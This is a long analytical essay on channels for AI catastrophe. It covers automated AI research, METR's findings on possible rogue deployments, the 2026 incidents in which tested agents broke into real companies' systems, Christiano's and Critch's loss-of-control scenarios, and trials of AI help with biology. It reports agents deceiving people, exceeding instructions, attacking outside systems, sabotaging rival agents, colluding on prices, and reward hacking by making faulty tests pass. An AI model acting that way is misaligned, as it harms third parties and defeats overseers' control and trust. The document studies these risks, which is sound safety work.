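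Anthropic's pace can be roughly compared with the scenario in AI 2027. If the overall pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI has raised the pace to 1.8 times the old one. AI 2027 assumes that algorithms contribute half of all progress, so they would have to improve 2.6 times as fast to produce that result. OpenBrain's multiplier for algorithmic progress reaches three in January 2027, so Anthropic in October 2026 would be on schedule or somewhat ahead. Mowshowitz puts it several months ahead. If the overall pace has risen to only 1.3 times the old one, which is METR's low figure, the multiplier would be about 1.5, roughly OpenBrain's level at the start of 2026.

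Outsiders can't settle which figure is right, because METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic says the material could help other developers go faster. METR was allowed to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can examine the argument from benchmarks, but they have to take the rest on trust. Even the redacted evidence isn't decisive, since METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

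METR saw no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. This is the most harmful of the redactions, because the finding matters a great deal to the dispute over whether automating one part of research merely moves the delay to another part.

In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the company was less certain in the private version of the same document. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it allowed that the true figure might exceed two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's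 Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Mowshowitz reports that Cotra, who now works at METR, read the November assessment as a sign that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

All of this concerns tasks with clear answers, and even these are becoming less useful for measuring progress. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. A benchmark can't show further improvement once models solve nearly all of it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the example of CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. Models succeeded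 about 20% of the time in 2024 and nearly all of the time fifteen months later.

### What METR found inside four companies

Faster research is dangerous mainly if the agents doing it can act against the company's wishes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined this possibility at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, and shared private information about how it used and monitored them.

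METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it very robust. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents also could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company had made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected robustness to increase substantially within months, so these limits may not have held through the year.

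The "motive" here was to finish a task or appear to have finished it. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to do so. Outside artificial scenarios, however, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. Cheating to complete an assignment is a different problem from plotting against a developer, though it could still do a lot of harm.

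METR acknowledges several weaknesses in this exercise. Any company could have left without the public finding out. Companies could redact private information, and METR, which depends on good relations with them, set a relatively high bar for objecting. It also left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on its main assessment. However, the companies had no right to approve the report before METR published it.

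### The incidents of 2026

Later that year, models reached real outside systems during tests at all four companies.

In the best known case, OpenAI agents left a testing environment and launched an autonomous cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers (Fortune, 2026). A post on the Korean PyTorch forum, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), summarizes an essay in which Dario Amodei argues for slowing the growth of AI capabilities, both because AI has begun to build its own successors and because of this attack. According to the post, the attack happened during an OpenAI evaluation of cyber capabilities, and a swarm of agents got into the infrastructure that runs Hugging Face's live service. METR has since published a brief investigation of how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together.

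OpenAI also describes disruption to its own research. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down a computing service used for training. It then paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behavior, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, while other research continued.

In four incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July 30 and September 9, Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests, according to the company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic still judged the models' behavior misaligned, because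 they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

Meta and Google confirmed similar events, saying that their models had also entered real businesses' systems during tests. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) covers Meta's case, and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) covers Google's.

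### Did they all begin in internal deployment?

Pistillo and colleagues call these events the first series of real-world "bounded" loss of control incidents, meaning ones that could cause great damage but that people can still contain, perhaps at great cost. They say that all of these incidents began in internal deployment.

The statement is broadly right for the incidents that the four companies described, because the developers were testing the models and no customer was using them at the time. Strictly, though, internal deployment means that only the developer uses the model. A company may well test a model that customers also use, in which case only the test is internal.

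The claim is too strong if it covers every such incident of 2026. UK government testers reported a case that isn't among Anthropic's four, and a government that tests a company's model is an outside user. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists another counterexample. In three events in October involving a company called Trajectory Labs, agents attempted exploits on Epoch's website during a third party's alignment evaluation. Pistillo and colleagues might exclude these events because an attempted exploit needn't succeed, but the events still show that testing carries this risk whoever conducts it.

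"Internal deployment" also describes an access route, which doesn't determine the channel. In these tests, researchers were studying the models, not using them to do AI research. A ban on using agents for AI research would have left the cybersecurity tests in place, so the same accidents could still have happened. The incidents are therefore weak evidence that automated research in particular is dangerous. They fit Carlsmith's idea of unintentional deployment much better, since nobody decided to release the systems.

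That still matters for the takeover argument, because a developer's mistake can be enough to let a model reach other people's computers, even if the model has no customers and isn't used in an office or a power grid.

The incidents are much weaker evidence about whether such a model would try to take power. Models in cybersecurity tests are told to attack systems, so an intrusion during a test reveals less about a model's aims than the same intrusion by a model assigned to book flights. Anthropic's description of models recklessly pursuing assigned tasks matches what METR had seen in the spring. The public record may also be incomplete. According to Fortune, evidence emerged in September that another swarm of OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki page and that OpenAI had not disclosed the takeover.

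A catastrophe would also require the AI systems to survive people's attempts to stop them. In July OpenAI could still shut down the service its agents were using, and there is no sign that the agents prevented it. Slowing the research was harder. On August 7, OpenAI confined a model called Astra to more secure environments because of early evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities. In the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analyzed, Astra-class models used 59% less computing power over the following week, but other models took up about 85% of what Astra had lost, and the total barely changed.

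## Could control be lost through ordinary firms and their AI agents?

A takeover that begins inside an AI company needs few users, but other scenarios for losing control depend on widespread use of AI. In those, the danger comes from banks, police forces and factories relying on AI for work that people no longer do or properly check.

### Christiano's two stories

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) describes two relatively slow ways AI could lead to catastrophe. He doubts that catastrophe would begin with one powerful, malicious system surprising its makers.

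One way control could be lost is by using AI to pursue goals that are easy to measure. Reducing reported crime is easier than preventing crime, because a police force can quickly see which methods lower the number of reports. Machine learning increases this difference, since it can try a huge number of methods and keep the ones that lower the number. A force that used AI this way might prevent some crimes, but it might also discourage complaints and hide its own failures. Companies using AI to increase profit would behave in much the same way.

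For a while people would notice such problems, choose better measures and ban the worst tricks. Christiano expects this to stop working once society is so complex that fixing the problems also requires AI, which again pursues something measurable. Many people would sense that something was wrong, but they would also be getting richer, and a country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. People might never reach a consensus that things had gone badly wrong.

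This threat requires wide adoption of AI, because otherwise other institutions could correct the failure. If a single police force games its statistics, journalists, courts and rival politicians can expose it. They would lose that ability only if they too relied on AI that pursued readership, case counts or votes. Using AI in firms' workflows would be enough to cause this, even if the officers, judges and reporters all kept their jobs.

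Christiano's other story is about AI systems that seek influence. Training keeps whatever behavior scores well, and a system that wanted influence would score well, because people give more responsibility to systems that do good work. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce such systems. It could happen often, because influence is useful for many different goals, as power is in Carlsmith's argument. But training changes a model gradually, so the model might learn to do roughly the right thing before it was sophisticated enough to scheme.

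At first these systems would be useful and look harmless, though occasionally one would fail badly, for example when an automated company stole money and disappeared. The catastrophe would probably come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems would malfunction, and the disruption would push others into situations unlike those they were trained on. Influence-seeking systems would then have less to gain from behaving well. Christiano calls this a "correlated automation failure". In a quieter version, military leaders would find that their automated forces ignored an order.

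Control could be lost through ordinary firms and their AI agents only if AI were adopted so widely that society could not recover from many systems failing together. Until then, people could switch the systems off and do the work themselves.

Both stories assume fairly broad deployment. Christiano adds that if AI progressed fast enough, he would expect the same basic problems to occur inside an AI lab. These two stories therefore require ordinary organizations to use AI, but such use only amplifies the general threat of misaligned systems gaining power.

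AI systems at different firms could fail together because many firms use the same model. Suppose ten power companies each rely on an AI system that has a 1% chance of failing in a crisis. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.01^10, or one in 100 billion billion. If all ten use the same model and the same unusual input defeats it, the chance is 1%. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* warns that operators may not notice such a failure, because systems that all make the same mistake appear to agree.

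Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) shows how alike agents can be. When 30 agents built on the same model started work on a game at the same time, 18 of them gave a code branch the same name. In another experiment, agents competing for limited computing capacity flooded the system with jobs, submitting 2.4 million in one run, of which the system accepted 117. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, since they will have different backgrounds and won't all be Claude models. The results support the "correlated" part of Christiano's story, but they aren't evidence that the agents wanted influence.

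### Critch's automated companies

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes a hypothetical "production web" of automated companies that nobody can control. The scenario begins with software that helps managers make profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can do almost all of their work, and companies that don't use it fall behind. Mostly automated companies in materials, construction and utilities start to trade with one another and with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Within a few years, most of these companies have no human workers.

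The companies sell people many cheap goods, which makes it hard to prove in court that they do harm. They also stop using banks, which are too slow for them, so regulators can no longer trace their transactions. Board members can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. By the time people agree that the companies' goals conflict with human survival, the facilities are too well defended, and too important to people's basic needs, for anyone to shut them down. The companies eventually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

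Critch tells several versions of the story. In one, engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and in another, the banks automate and keep up. They all end the same way because competition to produce more drives each of them. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Correcting or closing one company would likewise change little, because its competitors would take its place.

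Critch's story requires wide adoption because the automated companies must be able to supply one another with materials, power and machines without any human input. A single automated company would still depend on suppliers and customers who could refuse to deal with it. The story therefore requires both labor substitution and physical production, which makes it more demanding than either of Christiano's stories.

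It also has a gap, because competition alone doesn't explain why the web turns against people. A company whose AI faithfully served its shareholders could be just as automated and efficient as one whose AI did not. Critch answers that training for productive business practices would leave the companies with opaque goals that nobody chose. Alternatively, each system might serve its owner well and everyone else badly. Anthropic tested a small market in which three to eight agents sold goods, each told to maximize its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

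### How misalignment could spread after release

Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* explains how a company might test a model carefully, find nothing wrong and still end up with misaligned agents. A model with largely benign aims might adopt a harmful goal only in rare circumstances, such as during an unusually ambitious real task that no test resembled. It would not have to deceive its testers, because it would not have the goal during testing. If the goal were long-term, the agent would have a reason to recruit other agents to it. It could do this by leaving traces in shared code, altering memory files or changing the standing instructions that other agents receive.

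Redwood Research considers consistent misalignment of this kind quite unlikely in current models, which are poor at stealth and long-term planning. It is mainly concerned with agents inside AI companies, but agents at an insurer or a hospital may also share code, memory and messages.

Agents can also sabotage each other without any spread. Anthropic told three copies of a model to move the same piece of software to a new programming language, but gave each copy a different language and didn't mention the other copies. The agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts and wrote programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' work. Anthropic based the test on behavior it had seen in real use, and two departments of a firm could easily give their agents conflicting orders. Newer models did better, and 98% of runs with Claude Mythos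 5 ended in a truce.

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a goal could spread between AI agents by persuasion. The researchers gave six agents a shared coding project and secretly instructed one to promote an ideology, such as whale conservation or AI supremacy over humans. They counted another agent as converted if its memory file clearly advocated the ideology by the end. Harmful ideas spread less well than benign ones. Three of the models tested adopted AI supremacy at least some of the time, while GPT-5.4 and two Claude models never did. A short warning in an agent's instructions made it almost immune. The researchers had refined the messages over many generations to make them contagious, and they describe the risk as real but currently limited.

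Bad habits seem to spread between agents more easily than ideologies do. One such habit is reward hacking, which means earning a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained agents that reward hacked and found that other agents picked up the habit through code, shared memory and written plans. Agents built on small open-weight models could pass it to stronger commercial ones. Reward hacking could also cause a system to send more tasks to the agents that cheated, much as Christiano feared that good scores would bring influence.

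### Vaid's experiments on cheating

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) is the largest test of this kind, with 17 experiments and 20,111 agents. Vaid used six commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic, though about 80% of the agents ran on one of them, GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test had a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. Vaid instructed the agents to report any task they couldn't complete and not to write code just to satisfy a test. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

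When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that could read a record of their teammates' earlier submissions, each marked "accepted" if it had passed the tests. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% cheated. A follow-up experiment traced most of this increase to one sentence telling agents that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

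Catching cheats did not reliably prevent more of them. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. After an honest agent warned its teammates about the faulty test, 20% of them cheated if the cheat carried no label, but 82% did if the system had already accepted it. On a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, against 32% of the comparison group. This carryover mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

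Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbors. Each network included one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents, and nothing was labeled "accepted". Cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. Agents with at least one cheating neighbor broke the rule 44% of the time, compared with 2% for all others. Copying may not explain all of this, since some agents cheated before any of their neighbors had, and another experiment showed that watching honest teammates fail also encourages cheating. When Vaid gave the networks a different problem, none of the 3,055 submissions broke the rule.

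Parts of this setting resemble a software firm, where agents read each other's code, automatic tests decide what passes, and old work stays in a shared record. But Vaid gave agents a task that honest work could not complete, planted the first cheat in most experiments, and used only programming problems. In a firm, someone might fix the faulty test or delete the cheat. Cheating also depends heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test. But Hu and colleagues found that an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so this result doesn't show that Claude models are safe in general.

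The experiments fit Christiano's story about measurement much better than his story about influence. The agents passed a check at the expense of the work it was supposed to measure, and nothing suggests that they were seeking power.

### How much freedom do customers give their agents?

Any of these problems could become a catastrophe only if organizations let agents act without much supervision. The most detailed evidence on this is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). It covers use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and about a million actions by agents that customers built on its models.

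The median stretch of work in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds before the agent finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The longest 0.1% of stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October and January. New users let the agent work without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and very experienced users did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, which suggests that they were still watching.

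Among the customer-built agents, 73% of actions appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 in a million. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of all activity. Some agents retrieved patients' medical records or traded cryptocurrency, but Anthropic couldn't tell which of these actions were real and which were simulated. Claude rated the actions and could not see checks that customers carried out later.

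These figures probably understate how independently agents work now. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that an automatic check would by default replace users' approval of each action on most individual and team plans. In October the company extended this default to most of its apps on those plans. Anthropic says the check catches more dangerous commands than people do, so individual actions may become safer. But many customers will rely on the same check, and a flaw in it would affect them all.

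In *How are AI agents used?* (2026), Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute, examined 177,436 publicly available tools that connect agents to other software. Between November 2024 and February 2026, the share of downloads that went to tools for taking action, such as editing files or sending e-mail, rose from 27% to 65%. The number of tool packages that could make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

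Tools for health and infrastructure were downloaded far less often. A category that combined health care, industry, logistics, public safety and other fields made up about 1% of downloads. Medical tools typically helped with tasks such as processing images rather than authorizing prescriptions. Downloads are only a rough guide to use, however, and a hospital or power company is likely to build private tools that Stein could not count.

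Executives describe bolder use of agents than Anthropic's data shows. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* reports that, in a survey of 1,754 business and government leaders by EY and Oxford Economics, 41% said their organizations let agents make or approve important business decisions. Only 6% could monitor most or all of their agents, detect problems and recover from them. The survey and Anthropic's data can both be accurate, because an organization that lets an agent approve one important decision a month counts fully in the survey but adds almost nothing to a count of actions.

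### Will firms hold back?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor expect firms to keep people in charge for commercial reasons. They argue that a system must prove itself in minor tasks before anyone trusts it with major ones, and that one that ignored common sense would fail early. They point to self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo overtook more aggressive rivals. Cruise lost its license, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They accept that companies in many industries have cut corners on safety to compete, but argue that regulation can stop this. They leave military AI out of their analysis.

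Some firms are holding back. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on a VentureBeat survey of organizations that use autonomous agents. In August, 56% let agents make some changes to live systems without human review or were preparing to within a year, down from 75% in July. A drop that large in one month may partly reflect differences in who answered. But *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* (EconoTimes) reports that 75% of the 1,667 executives IBM surveyed said governance, risk or compliance had delayed AI-driven action. *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026) describes a Stack Overflow survey in which most organizations still limited their agents' autonomy, even though use had risen sharply.

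A firm has less reason to check its AI agents' decisions when other people bear the cost of mistakes. Suppose a person can review an agent's decision for $5 and catch any error, and one decision in 1,000 would otherwise cause $10,000 of damage. Skipping the review causes an average of $10 of damage per decision, so a firm that bears all the damage will keep the reviewer. If other people bear $9,000 of the damage, the firm's own average loss is only $1, so it saves $4 per decision by dropping the review. Its competitors then have to match the saving or charge more. Liability law can shift the cost back to the firm, but only if someone can trace the damage to its source.

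Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that this is sometimes difficult. A car crash is easy to blame on a manufacturer, but researchers still disagree about what harm social media algorithms have done, and regulators have been slow to act. Christiano's story about measurement resembles the social media case, because the reported numbers keep improving while real results get worse. A firm that saw only those numbers would have no commercial reason to take autonomy away from its agents.

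A good record is even less reassuring if a system seeks influence, because such a system would perform well as long as good work brought it more responsibility. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem, and note that developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to detect it. An ordinary firm that buys the model has to rely on the developer's tests, because it sees little more than the model's record at work.

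## Which channel would an AI-assisted biological attack depend on?

A biological attack could require only one person or a small group with a capable model, whereas Christiano's and Critch's scenarios require AI to be in use across much of the economy. Consumer chat is the most direct channel for such attackers today, because they would mainly need advice from AI. Chat amplifies the threat but isn't required. Skilled people could attempt an attack without AI, and an attacker who lost access to chatbots could get similar help from an AI agent built for biology. Office use of AI and the replacement of workers by AI are incidental to this threat.

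How an attacker gets access to a model matters more for this threat than the channel does. A company that hosts a chatbot can refuse a request or close an account, but nobody can do either when the model runs on the attacker's own computer.

### The stages of an attack

In broad terms, an attacker needs harmful intent, knowledge, laboratory skill, materials and a means of release. A fault tree would join these requirements with an AND gate, so lacking any one of them would stop the attack.

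| Stage | What AI could contribute | Likely channel | Who might still stop the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Little, since the attacker brings the aim | None | Police, people who know the attacker |
| Knowledge | Finding, combining and explaining published research | Consumer chat, or automated research in biology | The provider of a hosted model |
| Laboratory skill | Coaching a person, or running machines in the person's place | Consumer chat, or physical production | The operator of a remote laboratory |
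| Materials | Help with planning | Consumer chat | Suppliers that screen orders |
| Release | Help with planning | Consumer chat | Police, public health agencies |

Most research on uplift concerns knowledge and skill, so a large uplift in a trial doesn't mean attacks have become more likely by the same factor. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters what they would conclude if a future laboratory trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. The forecasters associated that result with twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The smaller increase makes sense if the other stages would still stop many attackers, or if much of the risk comes from people who don't need help with basic laboratory work.

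AI might also weaken the barriers at the materials stage. Companies that make DNA to order screen requests for dangerous sequences, and developers test whether their models could help a customer get past the screening. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports that the model could not reliably produce designs that both passed the screening and worked. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports that AI agents beat the median expert on a similar task. Both findings can be true if the experts could not do the task reliably either.

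### One attacker, many people with access

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in every million people with access to a fully cooperative model would attempt an attack, and that each attempt had a 1% chance of success. If 1,000 biologists had access, the chance of a successful attack would be about 0.001%. If ten million people had access, about ten would try, and the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.99^10, or nearly 10%.

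The relevant number is how many people could get dangerous help if they asked for it, not how many of the ten million used the model every day. An attacker can open an account or download a model on the day it becomes useful, so a count of current users leaves out anyone who hasn't started yet.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organizations doing biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos. As long as the safeguards work, a million new Fable subscribers would add little to the biological threat, while a thousand new Mythos users could add more, depending on how well Anthropic vets them.

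### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of whether AI helps beginners do real laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, researchers in Cambridge, Massachusetts, randomly divided 153 people into two groups. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. One group, of 77 people, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 people had only the internet.

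Both groups had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers gave them goals and a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions or teachers, so participants had to work out the methods themselves and choose supplies from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Together, the tasks modeled making a virus from its genetic sequence, but they used a virus that isn't known to cause disease.

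The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Active Site, which ran the trial, points out in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that with so few successes, one or two lucky participants could swing the result. The researchers had planned the trial assuming that 40.4% would succeed with AI and 18.8% without it. Because the tasks proved much harder than expected, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

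The researchers later pooled the results of all five tasks, including two simpler ones, in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have somewhat reduced the novices' chance of success or more than doubled it.

Other measures suggest that AI helped a little. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In the AI group, 68.8% of people succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

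Los Alamos National Laboratory had earlier run a much smaller pilot. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to get bacteria to make a precursor of insulin, some with an AI reasoning model and some with only the internet. The group with AI did somewhat better, but ten people are too few to tell a real effect from luck.

### Novices at a computer

AI made a much larger difference when the work required no laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity. Ten people without a science background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between using AI and using only the internet. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, usually did one longer task each, with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours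 for the hardest tasks.

The paper describes novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, and other publications have repeated the figure. However, it appears to be a ratio of odds, because the paper also reports that accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times as high. The odds of a correct answer rose from about 1:19 to about 1:5, close to a fourfold increase. The gain is large by either measure, but novices with AI still got most questions wrong.

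Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores. But the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison doesn't show that AI turned novices into experts. The AI models often scored higher alone than the novices who used them.

AI made no clear difference on one long virology task, where people without it scored 0.582 and people with it scored 0.534. The researchers had given both groups the key scientific paper, and they suspect this removed most of AI's advantage because nobody had to search for the right method. Mistakes in the task instructions and some refusals by the models also make the result less reliable. If the researchers' explanation is right, part of AI's benefit on other tasks came from finding the right source, which a patient person could do without AI.

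### Why the two trials can both be right

A large gain in knowledge may raise overall success only slightly when the next stage is difficult. Suppose AI triples a novice's chance of making a correct plan, from 20% to 60%, but only one novice in ten can carry out a correct plan. Overall success then rises from 2% to 6%. In groups the size of Hong's, that would mean one or two successes without AI and four or five with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

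Lack of manual skill is only part of the explanation, because the models also gave bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks from the DNA task in Hong's trial. Participants in this task first had to make a choice that required only a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, but many of them had requested several options, only some of them right, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of those succeeded.

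About 41% of the people with a workable plan therefore succeeded. If the same rate had applied to all 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, because people who chose well may also have been better at lab work, but it still suggests that better advice would have helped many of them. The reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the participants, and handle badly written questions better.

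SecureBio, the biosecurity organization that took part in the reanalysis, also published *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), which argues that people overrate hands-on experience as a barrier. The article distinguishes routine laboratory skills, which a person can learn in weeks or months, from the judgment needed to solve unfamiliar problems, which takes years to develop. It argues that the simplest forms of misuse require only the routine skills. As evidence that these are easy to acquire, it cites the roughly 7,500 students who compete each year to engineer biological systems.

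Those students usually have teachers, colleagues and a working laboratory, so they are weak evidence of what a person could learn alone and in secret. But the low completion rate in Hong's trial doesn't refute the argument either. The participants had at most 156 hours, about four weeks of full-time work, whereas a determined attacker could take a year. Even in that limited time, more than half of the participants without AI learned to grow cells.

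### Trials of later models

Hong's participants mostly used models that were current in June 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, and the results appeared in February 2026. In a note on lessons from the trial, METR (2026) reports that the trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Results that take this long to produce can only cover models that companies have already replaced. The 1.42 ratio is therefore a historical measurement, not an estimate of what a novice could do with the models of December 2026.

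Models have improved quickly on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical laboratory problems. Experts average about 22%, and novices with AI scored 27.7% in Zhang's trial. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.4% on its own. Bad advice was one of the things that hindered Hong's participants, so this improvement could matter in a laboratory too.

The trials that developers run themselves are faster, but they test written plans instead of laboratory work and use far fewer people. *Human uplift trials* (Future of Life Institute, July 2025) listed one such trial by Anthropic, with groups of eight to ten people, and none by the other six developers it examined. The six included DeepSeek and Meta, which had released open-weight models.

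In Anthropic's trial of Mythos Preview, biologists with PhD-level training but no weapons experience had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus. Graders checked each protocol for 18 possible critical failures, any of which would make it useless.

| Help available | Participants | Average critical failures, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
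| Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |

A control group of six people with only the internet did significantly worse than the Mythos Preview group. But nobody produced a complete protocol, and the best attempts had two critical failures. The Opus 4.6 group did worse than the group using its predecessor, possibly because the groups were small or because the earlier participants could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three. In a separate exercise, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic scenario, and graders judged none of the plans both likely to succeed and much improved by the model.

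By September, Anthropic was treating Claude Mythos 5.1 as able to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make known weapons with catastrophic potential. The company calls this a cautious assumption, not a firm finding. It concluded that the model could not replace the few world-leading specialists a team would need to develop a new kind of weapon.

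### Why novices may be the wrong people to study

Trials use novices because novices are common and because uplift is easiest to see in people who start with little ability. But the greatest danger may come from people who can already do most of the work.

Suppose an attack requires five steps. A trained biologist has a 90% chance of completing each of four steps but only a 10% chance of completing the fifth, for an overall chance of 0.9^4 × 0.1, or about 6.6%. If AI raises the chance at the fifth step to 50%, the overall chance becomes about 33%. A novice with a 10% chance at every step starts with an overall chance of one in 100,000, and the same help raises it to only one in 20,000. AI multiplies both chances by five, but only the biologist ends up with a substantial chance of success.

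Experience may also make AI's help more useful. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Anthropic observed that Mythos 5.1 produced overly optimistic plans and guesses at important quantities, and that users who knew how to challenge the model caught these errors more often. In an exercise on protecting crops, graders could not reliably distinguish the plans of general biologists paired with AI experts from those of teams with specialists.

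The evidence is mixed. Several experts who tested Mythos Preview thought it helped most where the user knew least, though one warned that people may fail to notice errors outside their own field. In Hong's trial, AI's effect on how well participants grew cells didn't clearly depend on their previous experience, but they were all novices, so the trial could hardly have detected a trained biologist's advantage.

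*Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five real cases, published in September, that also involved experienced users: scientists who used Claude for risky biology that Anthropic then blocked. These cases show that a trial limited to novices would miss some of the people developers worry about. They can't show who is most likely to misuse AI, because there are only five, all caught by one company, and a scientist's technical questions may be easier to flag than a beginner's vague ones.

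### Hosted chat and downloaded models

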